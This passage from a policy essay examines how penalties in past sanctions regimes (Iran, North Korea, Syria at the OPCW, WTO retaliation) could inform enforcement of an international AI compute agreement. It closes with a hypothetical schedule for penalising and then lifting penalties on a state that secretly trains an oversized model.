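Russia and China could not block the sanctions, but they have obstructed their supervision. They argue that the three governments skipped the agreement's dispute procedure and that the sanctions ended for good on 18 October. According to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), a bulletin from a New York research group, they rejected the experts proposed to monitor the sanctions and opposed an American request to update the list of names. The dispute then spread to committees unrelated to Iran. *Iran sanctions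 dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (Massoud, 2026) reports that by August the Council still had not agreed on chairs for its committees, the longest such delay in its history.

In September 2026 eleven Security Council members voted to extend the expert panel's mandate, but Russia and China vetoed the extension, according to Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). According to an editorial from the American state broadcaster VOA, the United States accuses Russia of breaching the sanctions by buying missiles from Iran and sending it attack helicopters. If that is true, the experts would have had to report on Russia.

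Snapback has not visibly changed Iran's conduct. UN inspectors still cannot verify what happened to 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. But nobody can isolate the effect of the sanctions, because the United States and Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and went to war with it in February 2026.

The negotiators of 2015 made the sanctions easy to restore but hard to lift again. The restored sanctions have no end date, and lifting them takes a new resolution that the United States, Britain or France could veto.

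### North Korea's sanctions lose their monitor

The UN Security Council has sanctioned North Korea since 2006 over its nuclear weapons. Every permanent member had to agree, and for about a decade they did. CSIS's *Russia's Veto* counts ten resolutions that Russia supported before it stopped complying with them. RTHK's *Russian veto ends monitoring of UN's N Korea sanctions* (2024) reports that in March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions, weeks after the panel said it was investigating arms transfers between the two countries. Thirteen members voted for renewal and China abstained.

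States must still obey the UN sanctions on North Korea. Eleven governments, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up their own monitoring team, but it had published only two reports by August 2026, whereas the UN panel reported twice a year. Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) says that some Council members doubt the team has the same authority as the panel. It also cites the head of the UN's nuclear agency, who estimates that North Korea has "a few dozen" warheads. A penalty that depends on a great power's consent can weaken years later, when that power's interests change.

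### Syria loses its vote

No state has a veto in the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). In April 2020 its investigators concluded that Syria's air force had used sarin and chlorine three years earlier. Its Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare all its chemical weapons and settle 19 open questions about its stockpile, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations*. Syria missed the deadline. In April 2021 the members voted by 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's rights to vote, stand for the Executive Council and hold office. Russia and China voted against the suspension but could not block it, because it needed only two-thirds of the votes cast.

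The suspension did ordinary Syrians no economic harm. It also did not change the behaviour of President Bashar al-Assad's government, which still had hidden munitions when rebels overthrew it in December 2024.

Under the 2021 decision, the penalty would end once the OPCW's director reported that Syria had completed every measure. Read strictly, this condition could have shut out the new government until inspectors had answered every question about its predecessor's weapons. In July 2026, 19 months after Assad fell, the Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus. DW reports that the council cited a "significant change in circumstances".

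### Trade retaliation

A country that wins a WTO case may raise tariffs against the loser if the loser keeps the offending rule. The tariffs may cover only as much trade as the winner lost. Members authorise the tariffs unless every member, including the winner, agrees not to.

Small countries have hardly used this right. In 2007 arbitrators allowed Antigua and Barbuda to retaliate against the United States by up to 21 million dollars a year in a dispute over online gambling. Antigua bought nearly half its imports from the United States but took only about one dollar in 5,000 of American exports, so tariffs would have raised prices in Antigua with almost no effect on the United States. The arbitrators let it suspend American copyrights and patents instead, but it has never done so. Brazil had more success in 2010, when it threatened retaliation over American cotton subsidies and the United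 States agreed to pay 147 million dollars a year into a fund for Brazilian cotton growers.

Since December 2019, a government that loses a WTO case has often been able to avoid this stage. The United States has blocked the appointment of new judges to the WTO's appeal court, so the losing government can appeal to a court with no judges, and the case stops there. Russia and China used the same method, blocking appointments, against the Iran committee.

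| Case | What set off the penalty | Who could block it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, 2025 | Notice from a participant in the agreement | Nobody at the vote, but two states blocked its monitoring | A new resolution, open to veto |
| North Korea, since 2006 | Council resolutions after nuclear and missile tests | Any permanent member | A new resolution, open to veto |
| Syria, 2021 | A missed 90-day deadline | More than a third of the votes cast | A report that Syria had complied; in practice, a decision after the government fell |
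| WTO retaliation | A ruling that the loser ignores | All members together; since 2019, often the loser alone | Removal of the offending rule |

### When the violator is the United States or China

Barnett expects an agreement to depend on the United States and China, each bringing in its allies. The two governments would then judge violations, though their own laboratories are the most capable of committing a large one. Each would also have to judge its allies, and Russia's protection of North Korea suggests that powerful states may protect their allies instead.

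Scher and colleagues propose a two-member council in which each country could veto a finding against itself. In the If Anyone Builds It draft, eight of the 15 council members could find against the United States. Each government would then choose whether to give up trade with the world's largest economy, and many would decide against it, as Antigua did.

Chip denial would hardly work against the United States, where Nvidia is based. Most of the world's AI chips are already in American data centres. Taiwan and South Korea could in theory stop supplying more, but they rely on the United States for their defence.

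Chip denial against China is largely in force already, so threatening it deters nothing. For the threat to work, an agreement would first have to give China access to the chips, with a snapback clause to withdraw that access.

### Reciprocal suspension, deposits and reputation

The simplest penalty between equally powerful states is to stop keeping the promise the other side broke. The law of treaties allows this after a serious breach, without a vote. In 2023 Russia suspended its part in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, alleging American violations. The United States then stopped sending Russia data on its own weapons and cancelled Russian inspectors' visas. No civilian lost income or medicine, but Russia did not come back before the treaty expired in February 2026, and each side knew less about the other's arsenal.

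Losing a rival's restraint could be a large enough penalty to deter a government from breaking an AI agreement. If that restraint is worth 50 billion dollars a year to the government, and a suspension would last ten years, the government risks losing 500 billion. With an even chance of detection, its expected loss is 250 billion, more than the 100-billion gain in the earlier example. But carrying out the threat means a second forbidden training run, which could put everyone in more danger. Reciprocal suspension therefore suits small breaches, such as a late report. It also cannot deter a government that expects its secret model to put it permanently ahead, because it would no longer need its rival's restraint.

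A powerful state could make itself easier to penalise by placing assets where others could take them. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest consider how the United States could assure rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One idea is for the United States to hand assets to a third party and forfeit them if it breaks its word. If the third party had to return them on a fixed date, however, the United States could wait until then to break its word. Patell and Guest therefore suggest that it keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips after a breach.

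To deter the 100-billion-dollar run in the earlier example, the deposit would have to exceed 200 billion dollars, or about 6.7 million H100s, a third of the world's frontier AI chips. If inspectors could find 90% of violations, 3.7 million H100s would be enough. The United States would also have to keep adding chips as the old ones lost value. Patell and Guest warn that a state with powerful AI might take its deposit back by force, although the host could destroy the chips first.

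When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of its foreign reserves. The reserves had in effect become a deposit that Russia could forfeit, though they were not set up as one. Russia may not have expected the freeze, which would explain why the risk did not deter it, but losing access to the money did not make it withdraw either.

If rival states held keys to each other's chips, they could penalise even a great power without a vote. But the United States would have to accept that China could stop American data centres, including those that hospitals use. It might accept this for a declared training centre, but it is very unlikely to do so for its military chips.

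Automatic triggers remove the need for a majority against the violator, but the Iran and WTO cases show that states can still undermine the institutions these triggers depend on. An AI agreement could keep inspectors and committee chairs in office until successors arrive, and fund them years in advance. It should also name who may use the trigger and who rules on disputes about it. In 2020 the United States tried to use the Iran agreement's snapback trigger two years after leaving the agreement, and nearly every other Security Council member said it no longer had the right to do so.

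Finke expects reputation to be the main restraint on a great power. He adds that a good reputation is worth most while states with and without advanced AI still gain from trading with each other, though those gains are uncertain. Patell and Guest are more doubtful. They think that American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and that a dominant country would care less about what others thought.

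The record is mixed on whether reputation keeps states in treaties. Only North Korea has announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 to build missile defences, and it has left the Paris Agreement twice. Concern for reputation seems to keep governments in a treaty when they have little to gain by leaving, but an AI agreement needs to keep the ones with the most to gain. Deposits and reciprocal suspension have more force, if both powers accept them before either has a clear lead.

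### Why penalties outlast their cause

Governments often add demands once a penalty is in place. Iraq had disarmed years before its embargo ended, but in 1997 US Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said Washington did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. Saddam Hussein therefore had little to gain by proving that he had complied.

Laws can also remain in force after they have served their purpose because nobody has a strong reason to repeal them. A 1974 US law tied normal trade with the Soviet Union to free emigration. In 1994 the US president found that Russia met the condition, but Congress did not exempt Russia until 2012, in the same law that imposed new sanctions over human rights. Producers who gain from a trade penalty also lobby to keep it, while most of the people it hurts live abroad and cannot vote.

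Obstruction by the penalised state's friends can also prolong the harm. The chairs of UN sanctions committees handle requests to remove names from sanctions lists, according to Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), and the committees also consider requests for exemptions. The Council's monthly presidents have filled in for the missing chairs on urgent business, but a long deadlock may still leave a wrongly listed person waiting, even though Russia and China say they want the sanctions gone.

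### Conditions, expiry dates and reviews of harm

Inspectors should be able to check whether a state has met the condition for ending a penalty, but the most accurate condition is often the hardest to verify. Finke identifies this trade-off in discussing when to relax limits on AI, and it also applies to lifting penalties. Requiring a state to delete a model addresses the real danger, but nobody can prove the deletion. Requiring it to hand over 5,000 chips is easy to check but leaves it with the model. As a partial substitute, Barnett suggests monitoring the computers on which the developer could run the model.

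An expiry date forces governments to justify a penalty again, but the voting rule matters as much as the date. In 2024 Russia wanted the UN Security Council to renew the North Korea sanctions every year. The United States offered only a review of whether they were still appropriate, according to Security Council Report's *Vote on Panel of Experts Mandate Renewal* (2024). Yearly renewal would have let Russia end the sanctions with its veto, whereas without an expiry date the United States can use its veto to block their repeal.

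The EU's sanctions on Russia lapse unless all 27 governments renew them. In December 2025 the EU made its freeze on Russia's central bank reserves indefinite, so that no single government could end it by refusing to renew it. An AI agreement could instead let a simple majority renew a penalty, with no veto for any state and no vote for the accused.

Somebody must also be able to enforce a penalty's expiry date. In 1999 the United States put 100% tariffs on Roquefort cheese and other European foods because the EU banned hormone-treated beef. Under American law, the tariffs ended after four years unless an industry that benefited asked to continue them. Nobody asked in 2007, but customs officers kept collecting the tariffs. A Miami company that imported toasted bread from Spain sued, and in 2010 a court ruled that the tariffs had lapsed in 2007.

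Reviews of harm should also affect whether penalties continue. Russia justified its 2024 veto partly by the burden on North Koreans, and other governments could dismiss this as an excuse because Russia was accused of buying North Korean arms. An independent survey would have made it harder for Russia to make the claim without evidence and for other governments to dismiss it. The agreement could suspend any penalty that such a survey linked to a medicine shortage, unless a majority voted to keep it.

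### An illustration: one violation from finding to lifting

The following schedule is hypothetical. A state laboratory in a country with an economy about the size of Canada's secretly trains a model with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the limit in the If Anyone Builds It draft. The training run takes about seven days on 5,000 undeclared H100s at full speed. The country belongs to an agreement whose council decides by majority, without the accused state. The country keeps some of its declared chips in a data centre abroad as a deposit.

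| Step | Measure | Who decides | Who might suffer | Safeguard | Ends when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1: inspectors report strong evidence | Pause new chip deliveries and ministries' rented computing time | The chief inspector | Universities waiting for chips | Hospitals and universities keep their own cloud contracts; the pause lapses after 14 days unless the council extends it | The state explains the evidence |
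| Day 14: the council finds a breach | Extend the pause; suspend votes and committee seats | The council | Universities, as before | Published reasons; appeal to arbitrators | Inspectors have sealed the 5,000 chips |
| Day 30: the state refuses entry | Freeze assets and ban travel for the laboratory, its brokers and the officials who approved the run | The council | The laboratory's other customers; families | A licence for hospitals, schools and phone networks on the same day; an independent reviewer | The person or firm cooperates, or the reviewer clears them |
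| Day 90: it still refuses | Stop larger sales of chips and chip-making machines; cut off the deposited chips | Supplier governments and the deposit's host, under laws passed in advance | Firms and researchers | Exempt up to 32 H100s per institution; supervised cloud access; a harm survey every three months | Inspectors have sealed the 5,000 chips |
| Day 180: expiry date | Renew the measures for six months, or let them lapse | The council | Everyone still affected | Publish the harm survey before the vote | The council does not renew |
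| Day 210: the state admits inspectors | Lift chip limits first, then listings, then restore votes | The chief inspector, unless two-thirds of the council object | Other countries, if copies of the model remain | Monitor the laboratory's computers for a year | The year passes without a new breach |

The schedule includes no embargo because a run of this size probably adds too little risk to justify one. The day 1 measures need no vote because a two-week pause does little harm if the evidence proves wrong. The country regains chips before voting rights because patients and researchers may need the chips, while only officials use the voting rights.

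The accused state might try to leave the agreement. Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, so a government that gave notice on day 1 would be out around day 120, before the first expiry date. The agreement should state that penalties for earlier breaches continue after withdrawal and end under the same conditions.

The pause in deliveries would probably fail against the United States. The council could still publish its finding and suspend the American vote, and other members could freeze officials' foreign accounts, though few would dare. The main material loss for the United States would be its deposited chips, and China could also suspend some of its own commitments. The pause would work against China only if the agreement had already reopened chip sales to it. In either case, the host of the deposit would have to be willing to cut off a great power's chips and safe enough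 from retaliation to do so.
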